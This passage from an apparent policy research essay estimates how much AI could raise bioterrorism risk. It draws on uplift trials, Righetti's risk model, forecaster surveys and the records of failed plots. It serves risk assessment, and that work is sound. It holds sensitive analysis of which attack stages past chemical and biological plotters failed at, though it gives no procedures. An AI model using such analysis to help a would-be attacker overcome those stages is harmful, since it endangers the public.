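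Such wide bounds show how little the trial reveals about attackers in general, but they don't help anyone choose a safeguard. Sensitivity analysis helps more, because it shows how the result changes under different assumptions about the missing group. In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) study a medical treatment, which corresponds to AI here. They assume its effect on the missing groups is some multiple of its effect on the well-represented group, then vary the multiple.

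They applied this to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, in which more patients completed treatment on methadone than on buprenorphine. About 90% of the wider patient population resembled people in the trial, and for them methadone raised completion by 24.9 percentage points. Methadone would still be better overall even if it lowered completion among the remaining 10% by four times as much, a fall of nearly 100 points and almost the worst case possible. The conclusion holds because that group is small, and it would be much less secure if the group made up 40% of the population, as in the attacker example.

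Multiples also fail when the observed group gains nothing, because any multiple of zero is zero. The analyst then has to enter the missing group's gain directly. The table does this for trained attackers, assuming that novices gain nothing.

| Assumed gain for trained people | Average gain if 10% of attackers are trained | If 40% are trained | If 70% are trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
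| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 points | 3 | 12 | 21 |

A policymaker can also work backwards from the average gain that would justify stricter safeguards. If that gain is 2 points, trained people would have to gain 5 points if they are 40% of attackers, or 20 points if they are 10%. Experts may find it easier to judge whether those gains are plausible than to estimate the average directly.

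### Advice from people who run uplift trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and most recruited whoever was convenient to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

Researchers can't recruit the attackers they care about, so they use students or professionals as substitutes. Paskov and colleagues warn that failing to state the limits of such a sample can lead to overconfident conclusions, especially when a decision depends on rare or hostile behaviour rather than an average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, states that researchers must decide which traits of a terrorist matter most for their sample. Results can be reweighted only by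 traits that were recorded, and several people interviewed for the standard suggested recording participants' education, scientific background, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural traits.

Participants who are easy to recruit may differ from attackers in more than scientific skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and to already know something about AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

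To account for differences in AI skill, the practitioners suggested testing participants' skill during recruitment, balancing it between the two groups, training participants, or adjusting the results afterwards. One of them expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

Paskov and colleagues list reweighting as one way to repair a trial after it ends, mainly when groups are imbalanced or participants drop out. They say it can't replace a good design, and they recommend basing policy on several studies that use different methods. They offer a range of options rather than a fixed procedure, and they don't say how to obtain weights for a population of attackers, which is the hardest part of reweighting a misuse trial.

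### Were novices the wrong people to test?

Critics of the Active Site trial have argued that it tested the wrong people. Past attackers were often not novices, and Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science. People with partial training may get more out of a chatbot than novices, and one problem that AI can solve may be all that holds them up. They are also likely to benefit from a new model earlier, so a developer who waits for a trial to show that novices succeed may tighten safeguards too late.

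The stage model supports much of this, because weak help adds successes mainly among people who would fail at only one stage. Researchers should therefore look for people with enough training to pass most stages but not all, rather than the most skilled people available. If 95% of professional virologists can already complete a task, a trial can't find a gain of more than 5 percentage points among them.

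Novices could still matter because of their numbers. If only 1% of attackers are trained and AI raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, AI would add about as many successes among novices if it helped just one in a thousand of them succeed. Whether a trial should focus on novices or trained people therefore depends on each group's share of attackers as well as how much each group gains.

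There are also practical reasons for starting with novices. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that teams of experts are harder to recruit, and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Similarly, a researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Trained people also vary widely. A researcher three years out of a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, but AI may help them in different ways. In a small trial, chance could put more of the stronger experts in one group. Trial designers can reduce this problem by giving each participant two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. But what participants learn from the first task may help them with the second, and two laboratory tasks are rarely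 equally hard.

Trials with skilled people raise an ethical problem because they could bring a participant closer to being able to cause harm. Using a harmless task reduces this danger, though the skills may transfer to harmful ones. Attackers could also learn from the results which obstacles AI removes. Righetti says studies of dual-use work (research that could also help someone make a weapon) require more responsible oversight. He still considers them feasible and essential, and wants researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now.

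Testing novices was a reasonable way for Active Site to find out what AI does for novices. Applying its result to all attackers requires assuming either that trained attackers are very rare or that they gain no more from AI than novices do.

### Recruiting people who fail at one stage

Researchers could build a whole trial around people near the threshold instead of adding a second phase to a trial of novices. They would recruit people with some laboratory training, have them attempt a harmless sequence of tasks, and select those who fail exactly one. A random half would retry that task with AI and the other half without it. Everyone would then attempt the whole sequence, since passing one task in isolation doesn't show that a person can put all of them together.

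The main trial could be fairly small. If AI raised the pass rate from 15% to 40%, about 49 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Finding those 98 or so people would be the expensive part, because if one person in ten qualified, the researchers would have to screen about 980.

The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that price, putting 980 people through a full laboratory trial just to screen them would cost about $12 million. Screening them with a short test at a hypothetical $1,000 per person would bring the total, including the main trial, to about $2.2 million. These figures are rough, because many of Active Site's costs would not grow with the number of participants. Righetti says the trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and he considers a shortage of talented staff a bigger barrier than cost.

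A short test will misclassify some people, and when few of those screened are near the threshold, even a decent test can select mostly the wrong ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people screened are near the threshold. The test selects 80 of them, but also 135 (15%) of the other 900. Only 37% of the 215 people selected are near the threshold.

If AI adds 25 points for people near the threshold and nothing for the others, the average gain in the trial will be only about 9 points. Detecting that would take about 285 people in each half, assuming 15% of those selected would pass without AI. The researchers would have to screen about 2,650 people, and the total cost would rise from $2.2 million to almost $10 million.

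Screening everyone twice and keeping only those selected both times would help. If the two tests made independent errors, 76% of the people selected would be near the threshold, but the researchers would lose 36 of every 100 suitable people. The errors would probably not be independent, because someone who reads instructions carelessly may do so in both tests.

If the researchers know how often the test is wrong, they can correct for it. Dividing the 9-point average by 37% recovers the 25-point gain, provided the wrongly selected people gain nothing. The correction enlarges the margin of error by the same factor, so it removes the bias without restoring the lost precision.

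A written screening test might also reject people who are good at lab work but bad at explaining what they do. If AI helps these people more or less than it helps those who get into the trial, the results would need reweighting for that too.

A screened trial would estimate how much AI helps people near the threshold, which is one of the gains used in reweighting. If AI raises their success rate by 25 percentage points and they make up 5% of attackers, helping this group adds about 12 successes per 1,000 attackers. If they make up only 0.5%, it adds about one.

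## How many motivated people are just short of being able to attack?

Nobody has counted them directly. The most detailed published attempt at something similar is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He estimates how many people could recreate a known virus and release it, how many of them would try in a given year, and how AI might change both numbers. The model covers only individuals and very small groups who want to cause an epidemic, so states, larger groups, chemical weapons and agents that don't spread between people would need separate estimates.

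### The model

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. $L$ is the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. $O$ is the share of those people who would also manage everything else, such as obtaining materials, avoiding arrest and releasing the virus. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of serious effort. $E$ is the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

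He estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" here), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The table shows his rounded central estimates, with arrows for the values that change in his AI scenario.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
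|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try, per million per year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic ($E$) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Righetti assumes the effect of AI rather than measuring it, and asks what would follow if AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a randomized trial would find that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a virus-reconstruction procedure within three months. In the second, a panel of judges would rate science graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The Active Site trial, a simpler version of the first test, found no significant effect.

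Even a trial that met the first threshold exactly would support only one arrow in the table, the rise from 1% to 11%. Righetti reasons that AI capable of producing that rise would probably also help biology PhDs, and that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved, but the sizes of those effects are his judgement.

### Where the estimates come from

The number of people is the best-supported input. Righetti starts with US records of how many people earn each kind of degree every year and multiplies by the number of past graduating classes still of working age. He gives older classes less weight because they were smaller and some of their graduates' skills are out of date. He removes people who could not afford the equipment, then multiplies by about 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. For biology PhDs, this gives roughly 100,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing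 it with private sources.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. In the only earlier numerical estimate he found, 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75%. A survey he used for several inputs implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. As a rough check, he looked at how often people make mistakes in other demanding procedures, including surgery and flying gliders. His final ranges are 0.1% to 4% for science graduates and 5% to 50% for PhDs.

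To estimate the likelihood of operational success, he compared past attempts to acquire unconventional weapons with other difficult crimes, including elaborate heists and plots to kill US presidents. He then adjusted the estimate because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable or determined than average, and so more likely to succeed outside it. The same dependence between stages complicated the earlier formulas.

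Righetti's calculation uses the operational row as the share of people who succeed, although his summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". His discussion confirms that the row means success, because he argues that PhDs are better placed to overcome these obstacles. On this reading, PhDs make up about three quarters of the successful attempts in the baseline, whereas taking the label literally would give about a third. The report also gives the figure for science graduates as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. The calculations below use 26%, which comes closest to reproducing his results.

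The 20% chance of an epidemic depends partly on the attacker's choices and partly on things outside anyone's control, such as how well public health measures work. Righetti based the estimate largely on private conversations and withheld some details as too sensitive to publish. He gave the survey answers little weight because respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable design exists.

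### Most people give up

The laboratory success rate depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that each doubling of the time required halves the number of people still working. Of those who work for a month, about 32% last three months, 16% last six, 8% last a year and 4% last two years.

He based this curve on case studies of terrorist plots, research on how attackers prepare, and the survey. As a check, he compared it with how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. These show a broadly similar pattern, though they are different from planning a terrorist attack.

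The curve could be wrong in either direction. People who lose interest after a month seldom appear in databases of plots, so real attackers may give up sooner than the case studies suggest. But many recorded plots ended because the police intervened, and some of the plotters would have continued.

The next table combines Righetti's curve with the survey's median estimates of a science graduate's chance of success after three, six and twelve months. It assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months, and that people in each later row have the success rate for the shortest time in that row.

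| How long they keep trying | Share of people who start | Chance of laboratory success | Successes per 1,000 people who start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| Over 12 months | 8% | 7% | 5.6 |

The total is about 10 per 1,000, which matches the model's 1%. More than half of the successes (63% in Righetti's own calculation) come from the 8% who carry on for over a year.

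This small group can't raise the overall success rate much, however much AI helps them. Even if AI made success certain for everyone who keeps trying for a year, the overall rate would reach only about 8.4%, short of the 11% in the AI scenario. If AI helped only those who last at least six months, they would need a 68% success rate to bring the overall rate to 11%. If it helped everyone who lasts at least three months, a 34% success rate would be enough. So to have the effect Righetti considers, AI has to help people who would otherwise give up within months.

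AI could add to the risk by saving time. In an example from Righetti, ten people are willing to spend one month on a weapon, but only two of them are willing to spend three. One month allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success, while three months allow three attempts and a 50% chance overall. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into one month, the average rises to five, with no change in how long anyone is willing to spend.

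Differences in persistence also make it harder to apply a trial's result to attackers. Righetti assumes that a 10-percentage-point gain in a three-month trial means the same gain for all science graduates who try. But trial volunteers have reasons to stay for three months, while about two thirds of the attackers in his model would have quit by then. If only those who lasted three months gained the 10 points, the overall success rate would rise by about 3 points, from 1% to 4%. The true gain could be larger, because people who persist longer might benefit more, and early progress might persuade some to continue.

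### How many people would try

For individual attackers, the rate of attempts is the least certain input. Righetti's range for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million people per year, a factor of 100.

In one comparison, Righetti looks at past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and estimates how many of the people involved might have pursued an epidemic if they could have. His estimate is about 0.01 per million science graduates per year. Another comparison is with plots to assassinate US presidents. He counts 32 of these since the Second World War, and in his appendix he calculates a rate of one per 400 million adults per year, or 0.0025 per million. The main text instead gives 32 per 400 million, or roughly 0.1 per million, which appears to be a mistake.

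The model's rate of 0.03 lies between 0.01 and 0.1, but it is above both comparisons if the appendix is right about assassination plots. The appendix also ends with a lower overall estimate of one person in a billion per year, which is one-thirtieth of the rate the model uses for science graduates.

If every group's rate is too high by the same factor, correcting the rates lowers the yearly risk by that factor both with and without AI, so the proportional increase from AI stays the same. Whether motive is rare therefore greatly affects the size of the risk, but has less effect on how many times larger AI would make it.

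Righetti gives biology PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates, because PhDs are more likely to know that such an attack is possible and their better chance of success gives them more reason to try. The survey respondents' median estimates differed a hundredfold, at about 1 in 100,000 per year for experts and 1 in 10 million for non-experts. Righetti considers some of the survey's answers unreasonably high and treats them as an upper limit.

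### What the model predicts

Righetti ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. The table gives his central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15–12.75%] |
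| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [about 1,000–305,000] |

Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths per year at about $100 billion. He considers this enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Righetti assumes that AI helps attackers, so the risk in the model is higher with AI even though the intervals for the two scenarios overlap a great deal. They overlap because the level of risk is very uncertain, and most of that uncertainty comes from inputs that affect both scenarios, such as how many people would try and how easily an epidemic would start. If motive is unusually rare, for example, both risks are low, but the risk with AI is still higher.

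The death figures are probably lower than "expected deaths" in the usual sense of an average. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people gives an average of 3,750 deaths per year, almost twice the published figure. This is probably because Righetti reports the median of his simulations, and a few simulated cases with very high death tolls raise the average much more than the median.

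The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to attempt an attack. In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers identify agents that could spread widely. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.3% and expected deaths rise to 52,000.

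### Who supplies the added attempts

Righetti does not divide the increase among his three groups, but his rounded inputs are enough to do so. The figures in the table below are calculated from the first table and do not appear in his report. An attempt counts as successful if someone makes the virus and releases it, whether or not an epidemic follows.

| | Able, without AI → with AI | Successful attempts per year, without AI → with AI | Share of the rise |
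|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 → 40,000 | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 12% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 → 572,000 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 → 520,000 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 | 20% |
| All | 124,000 → 1,132,000 | 0.008 → 0.057 | 100% |

The totals for capable people are somewhat higher than Righetti's, because multiplying central estimates does not exactly reproduce the results of a simulation. The yearly risks are closer to Righetti's. Multiplying the number of successful attempts by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it.

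Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the successful attempts without AI but only about an eighth of the increase with AI. Science graduates account for about two thirds of the increase. This fits the earlier two-group calculation, in which the powerful group was more likely to be the source of an attack but the weak group supplied most of the added attacks. The science graduates' share of the increase stays between 67% and 72% if operational success is set at 33% or 50% instead of 26%.

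The result depends much more on the relative rates at which people in each group try. If PhDs were a hundred times as likely to try as science graduates, as the survey's medians suggest, and the rate for everyone else fell in proportion, PhDs would account for about 59% of the increase. Nobody can measure this ratio well, and a tenfold change in it is enough to change which group contributes most to the increase.

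Nearly half of the increase also depends on the assumption that AI makes more people try. If the rates of attempts stayed the same, successful attempts would rise to 0.034 per year instead of 0.057, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%. If more people tried but were no more capable, there would be only about 0.002 more successful attempts per year, because most of the new people would fail. The extra attempts matter more in the AI scenario because the people making them also become more capable.

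A trial that found exactly the 10-point gain Righetti describes would directly support an even smaller part of the increase, about a third. Raising science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, with nothing else changed, would add 0.016 successful attempts per year, so risk would rise about threefold rather than sevenfold. The other two thirds of the increase depend on how much AI helps the other groups and how many more people it encourages to try.

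### Able, willing and near the threshold

Most of the 89,000 people who could carry out an attack in Righetti's model will never want to. The figure is a count of the people who need to stay peaceful, and it gives little indication of how many attacks to expect.

Far fewer people are willing. If Righetti's rates apply equally to everyone in each group, about 2.6 people per year would start trying without AI. Nearly all of them would come from the two larger groups, and only about one in 330 would succeed in making and releasing a virus. At the appendix's rate of one in a billion, one person would start every four or five years.

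Near-threshold actors are willing to attack but not able to. The model gives an upper limit on how many of them AI would help to succeed. Among those who would have tried anyway, AI adds about 0.026 successful attempts per year, or one every 38 years. That is about one for every hundred people who start. The million or so people who are able to attack with AI include vast numbers who crossed the same threshold but never wanted to attack.

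The remaining 46% of the added successes come from people who try only because AI is available. These people are near-threshold actors only if they already wanted to attack and held back solely because they expected to fail. If none of them count, near-threshold actors account for at most 54% of the increase. For them to account for more than half, at least 92% of the added successes among people who would have tried anyway would have to come from those who had failed at exactly one stage.

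In the rounded calculation, everyone whom AI enabled to attack needed help only with laboratory work, because AI improves laboratory success and leaves operational success unchanged. But Righetti keeps operational success constant because he expects two effects to cancel out. AI would help people with operations, but those who needed it to get through the laboratory stage would be less capable than those who didn't. Some of them would therefore need help at both stages, and a few such people would be enough to push the near-threshold share below half.

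The model's stages are also broad, which puts more people in the near-threshold group. The laboratory success stage alone includes understanding a procedure, carrying it out by hand and working out why it failed. Righetti's model therefore gives only weak support to the claim about near-threshold actors. Testing the claim would require knowing how many separate problems each person had, and the evidence behind the model doesn't include that.

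### Attempts nobody hears about

Estimates of how many people are willing to attack rely on recorded attempts, and many attempts are never recorded. Someone who buys equipment, fails for two months and gives up may never be noticed. Police may also stop a plot without publicising it, and US local authorities do not have to report every such case to the federal government. For ricin, a poison made from castor beans, the public record suggests about 0.3 US incidents per year, but some experts told Righetti that more than 10 people per year intend to use it.

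Unrecorded attempts make willingness look rarer than it is. They probably also make would-be attackers look more capable, since a plot that gets far is more likely to leave evidence than one that collapses early. Correcting the records would therefore raise the estimated number of people who try but probably lower the share who succeed. Without AI, these two corrections could largely cancel out in an estimate of successful attacks. With AI they might not, because AI might help the people whose failures went unrecorded. Whether those people are near the threshold depends on why they failed, which is unknown if nobody recorded the attempt.

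The absence of a deliberate epidemic so far is only weak evidence about how many motivated people are just short of being able to attack. If hidden attempts meant that every rate in the model except the success rates should be ten times higher, the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI would be about 1.6%. There would still be a 72% chance of no epidemic in twenty years.

Past records also can't show how willingness will change. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five per year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. A frightening news story or an attack that others copy could cause a similar rise in interest in biological weapons. An estimate of interest averaged over several decades would then be too high for most years and much too low for a few.

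### Other estimates

Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records to review his model and give their own estimates. Their median estimate was lower than his, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The experts alone put the number of capable people at 75,000 without AI and 350,000 with it, a much smaller increase than his. The reviewers had read his reasoning in a draft, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

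Righetti also discusses the biologist Kevin Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Congress, in which Esvelt estimated that more than 500 people per year earn US doctorates that give them the necessary skills. If the US accounts for a third of the world total, as Esvelt says it does for virology, twenty years of graduates comes to about 30,000 people. Righetti gets almost the same number by assuming that 20% of 150,000 PhDs could succeed in the laboratory. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the virologist Angela Rasmussen disputed Esvelt's estimate. She replied that far fewer virologists have these skills, and said that she had spent half her own doctorate trying to get one such procedure to work.

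*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the survey behind several of Righetti's inputs, also asked about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

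This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates describe different events. The epidemic in the survey has to kill ten times as many people as the one in Righetti's scenario, and the survey question is not limited to lone attackers. The survey also asked about AI's own performance on tests, while Righetti's scenario requires people to perform better with AI's help. Righetti used the same respondents' answers for parts of his model, so the survey is not an independent check on it.

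The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey is a better comparison. Its forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with about twice the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. In Righetti's model, the risk also doubles if laboratory success rises fivefold for everyone except PhDs and nothing else changes. The two estimates roughly match, with risk rising much less than novices' skill. But the forecasters were considering accidents as well as attacks, so they may have had different reasons for their estimate.

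Learning the trial's real result changed the forecasters' estimates of the chance of an outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered both rounds, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They lowered their estimates of novices' ability to recreate a virus much more.

They also expected progress to be slow. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If about 6% still succeeded with the internet alone, the gain in 2030 would be around 5 percentage points, half of what Righetti's scenario requires. The real gain may be larger, because forecasters have underestimated AI before. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected none of the AI capabilities they were asked about to arrive before 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks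 from LLMs* reported that AI systems already had some of them. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, mandatory screening of DNA orders and other measures would bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

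## At which stages did past chemical and biological plots fail?

Some failed plots left records, which are the only direct evidence of what real attackers lacked. If many of these plotters were capable of every stage but one, near-threshold actors have been common among past attackers. If most lacked several things, modest AI help would have changed few outcomes.

### Six cases and five stages

The four stages used so far leave out organisation and secrecy, which both matter in histories of real plots. Organisation is a group's ability to plan the work, pay for it and keep its people working together. Secrecy means avoiding discovery by the police until the attack. In the table, organisation replaces planning and secrecy is a fifth stage. Secrecy is more a condition than a step because it has to last from beginning to end, but an attack usually fails without it.

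"Untested" means that the plot ended before anyone could see whether it would have passed that stage.

| Case | Organisation | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical (Tokyo, 1995) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed, if the aim was mass death | Passed, barely |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological (1990s) | Passed | Unclear | Failed | Failed or untested | Passed |
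| Al-Qaeda, biological (Afghanistan, until 2001) | Unclear | Unfinished | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Islamic State, chemical (Iraq and Syria, 2014–17) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed, with limited harm | Hardly needed |
| Islamic State, chemical (Sydney, 2017) | Unclear | Unclear | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Jihadist toxin plot (Cologne, 2018) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Untested | Failed |

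Aum Shinrikyo was well funded. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Drawing on a history of the cult by Richard Danzig and colleagues, he writes that one of its biological efforts failed in production and that its attempts at delivery failed too. These may be the same failure, since a harmless product would not have hurt anyone however it was delivered. If so, the attempts don't show whether the cult could have delivered a working weapon.

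The cult's sarin programme is the only one of the six that was tested at every stage and failed at just one, delivery. If success means achieving what the cult had hoped for, production failed too, because the cult never made sarin on the scale it intended. The poor delivery was also partly a result of trouble with secrecy, because the cult expected a police raid and attacked in a hurry.

After invading Afghanistan in 2001, US forces found documents and facilities from the beginnings of an al-Qaeda biological programme. The war ended the programme before it reached production, and the finds don't show how many later stages al-Qaeda would have failed.

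The Islamic State made its own chemical agents in Iraq and Syria and used them repeatedly. It controlled territory there, so it didn't have to hide from a police force. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), a report on the University of Maryland's records of such plots, describes a cell of its supporters in Sydney, who did have to hide and who took orders from a controller in Syria. The cell gave up its first plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons and targets differed. Still, the same organisation got much further where it could work openly, and the need to hide probably made the other stages of the plot harder in Sydney.

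The Cologne case looks most like a near miss. Righetti lists the man as a jihadist who had already produced a toxin, and German police arrested him in June 2018 before he used it. He is known to have failed only at the secrecy stage, but he might later have failed at delivery too.

One of the six cases fits the near-threshold pattern by one definition of success, and another might. Neither clearly meets the condition that AI help could have closed the gap, because it is not obvious that a chatbot would have stopped Aum Shinrikyo from rushing or kept the Cologne plotter from being noticed.

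### Why failed plots look like near misses

A case history normally ends at the first failure, so it shows only that failure, even if the plotters also lacked other things they needed. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) models lone attacks that are simpler than chemical or biological ones, such as stabbings and bombings. It treats a plot as a series of phases, all of which the attacker must complete. The attacker can give up or be forced to stop at any time. The plot then ends permanently, and an observer learns nothing about the remaining phases.

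The 10,000 weak actors from earlier, who pass each of four stages with probability 0.1, show how misleading a record of where plots stopped can be. If each plot ends at its first failure, about 9,000 end at planning, 900 at acquisition, 90 at production and 9 at delivery, and one succeeds. Complete records would show 9,999 plots that each failed at one stage, but only about 36 of those actors would have passed the other three.

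The files would also make planning look by far the hardest stage, although all four are equally hard. If the police and the press hear only about plots that reach production, the historian sees 100 cases, 90 of which failed at production, and concludes that production is the hardest stage. Of the 99 failures among these 100 cases, 18 would have passed every stage except the one where they failed.

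For the more capable population, with a pass rate of 0.7, the corresponding share is 82%. Case histories from the two populations would look much the same, each with a single failure at production or delivery. But of the plots that reached production, about 1% would succeed in the weak population and 49% in the capable one. The proportion of recorded plots that succeed therefore seems a better clue to capability than the failures themselves.

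### What the Maryland database counts

The best-known source for that proportion is the University of Maryland's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by violent groups and individuals outside government. Righetti reports that it contains 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. He reports that lone actors succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%). For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts succeeded (20%), including 10 of the 48 by lone actors (21%).

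Binder's own summary of the database, which covers 1990 to 2024, suggests that these successes are attacks, not acquisitions. The table compares the two accounts, with approximate numbers where Binder gives only a percentage.

| | Attempts, per Righetti | "Successful", per Righetti | Events, per Binder | Attacks or attempted attacks, per Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 593 | 284 |
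| Biological | 130 | 26 | about 132 | 28 |
| Lone actors | 82 | 21 | about 84 | not given |

The small differences could come from updates to the database. But more plotters must have obtained a weapon than attacked with one, because some never used theirs. Righetti's 263 is therefore probably a count of attacks. If so, more than 45% of the recorded plots got past acquisition, and the figures for lone actors and biological agents also understate their acquisition rates.

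An earlier count, in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014), separates obtaining an agent from using it. It lists 88 events in the United States between 1990 and 2013. In 47 of them someone used an agent, in six someone had one but didn't use it, and in 35 the plot ended earlier. So 60% obtained an agent, and 89% of those went on to use it. These figures suggest that the plots that fail mostly do so before anyone obtains an agent, but they probably overstate this. The 35 include people who only discussed the idea, and someone who quietly keeps a poison and never uses it is unlikely to be counted.

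Counting every attack as a success is also generous. START, the Maryland research consortium that runs the database, has described its contents as 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 successful attacks. Binder counts 284 cases in nearly the same set as those 283, but calls them "attacks or attempted attacks". The agent is known to have injured someone in 159 of his 284 cases and to have killed someone in 65. (He gives the 65 as 31.3% of attacks, but it is 23%.) In another 28, there is too little information to count the dead. The share of recorded plots that succeeded is 48% if success means using an agent, 27% if it means injuring someone and 11% if it means killing someone.

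Most of these plots also bear little resemblance to the attacks people fear AI could enable. Chemical agents were involved in 77% of all events and biological agents in 22%. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which don't spread from person to person, and the database records no biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 that used anything else. At least 43% of all the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. The overall success rate of about half, close to the 49% given above for the capable population, therefore mostly reflects people who chose simple weapons, often in war zones. It doesn't show that the typical plotter was close to making a sophisticated weapon.

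The second count that analysts often use comes from Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), a catalogue of the illicit use of biological agents since 1900. Righetti counts 14 twentieth-century cases in it of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. That is 57%, almost three times the rate he takes from the Maryland data for biological agents. He expects the 57% figure to overstate the chance of success for the attackers who concern him, and 14 cases would be too few for a precise estimate even if they were a fair sample. The two sources also start counting at different points. In the Maryland data, someone who only talks about a weapon counts as an event, and including more such people lowers the success rate without changing what attackers can do.

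### The plots that are missing

The Maryland researchers work only from public sources, so their database misses the attempts that nobody hears about.

The database's breakdown by ideology suggests that its share of attacks depends heavily on which failed plots become known. All 22 of its anti-abortion events were attacks, compared with two of its 22 right-wing events. Competence alone surely doesn't explain so large a gap. Anti-abortion plotters may have used weapons that were easier to get, but their failed plots also probably went unnoticed, while the police watched right-wing groups closely enough to find plots early. There is a similar gap between countries. Attacks make up 42 of the 52 events in Iraq but only 49 of the 125 in the United States, where the courts and the press publish far more about plots that the police break up.

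Older collections of incidents can exclude failed attempts by design. *Toxic Terror*, a book of case studies, describes a 1994 survey of more than 244 chemical and biological incidents since the First World War. In 60% of them someone used an agent, in 30% someone threatened to, and in 10% someone acquired an agent and did nothing more with it. These categories add up to 100%, so the survey includes no cases where someone tried to get an agent and couldn't, and it can't be used to estimate how often attackers fail at acquisition.

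Abandoned plots are probably the largest gap in the record. Binder counts only 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, about 5% of all events. In Righetti's model, two thirds of people who work on a biological weapon for a month stop before the end of the third month. The model covers a narrower group and its dropout curve may be wrong, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless most abandoned efforts go unrecorded.

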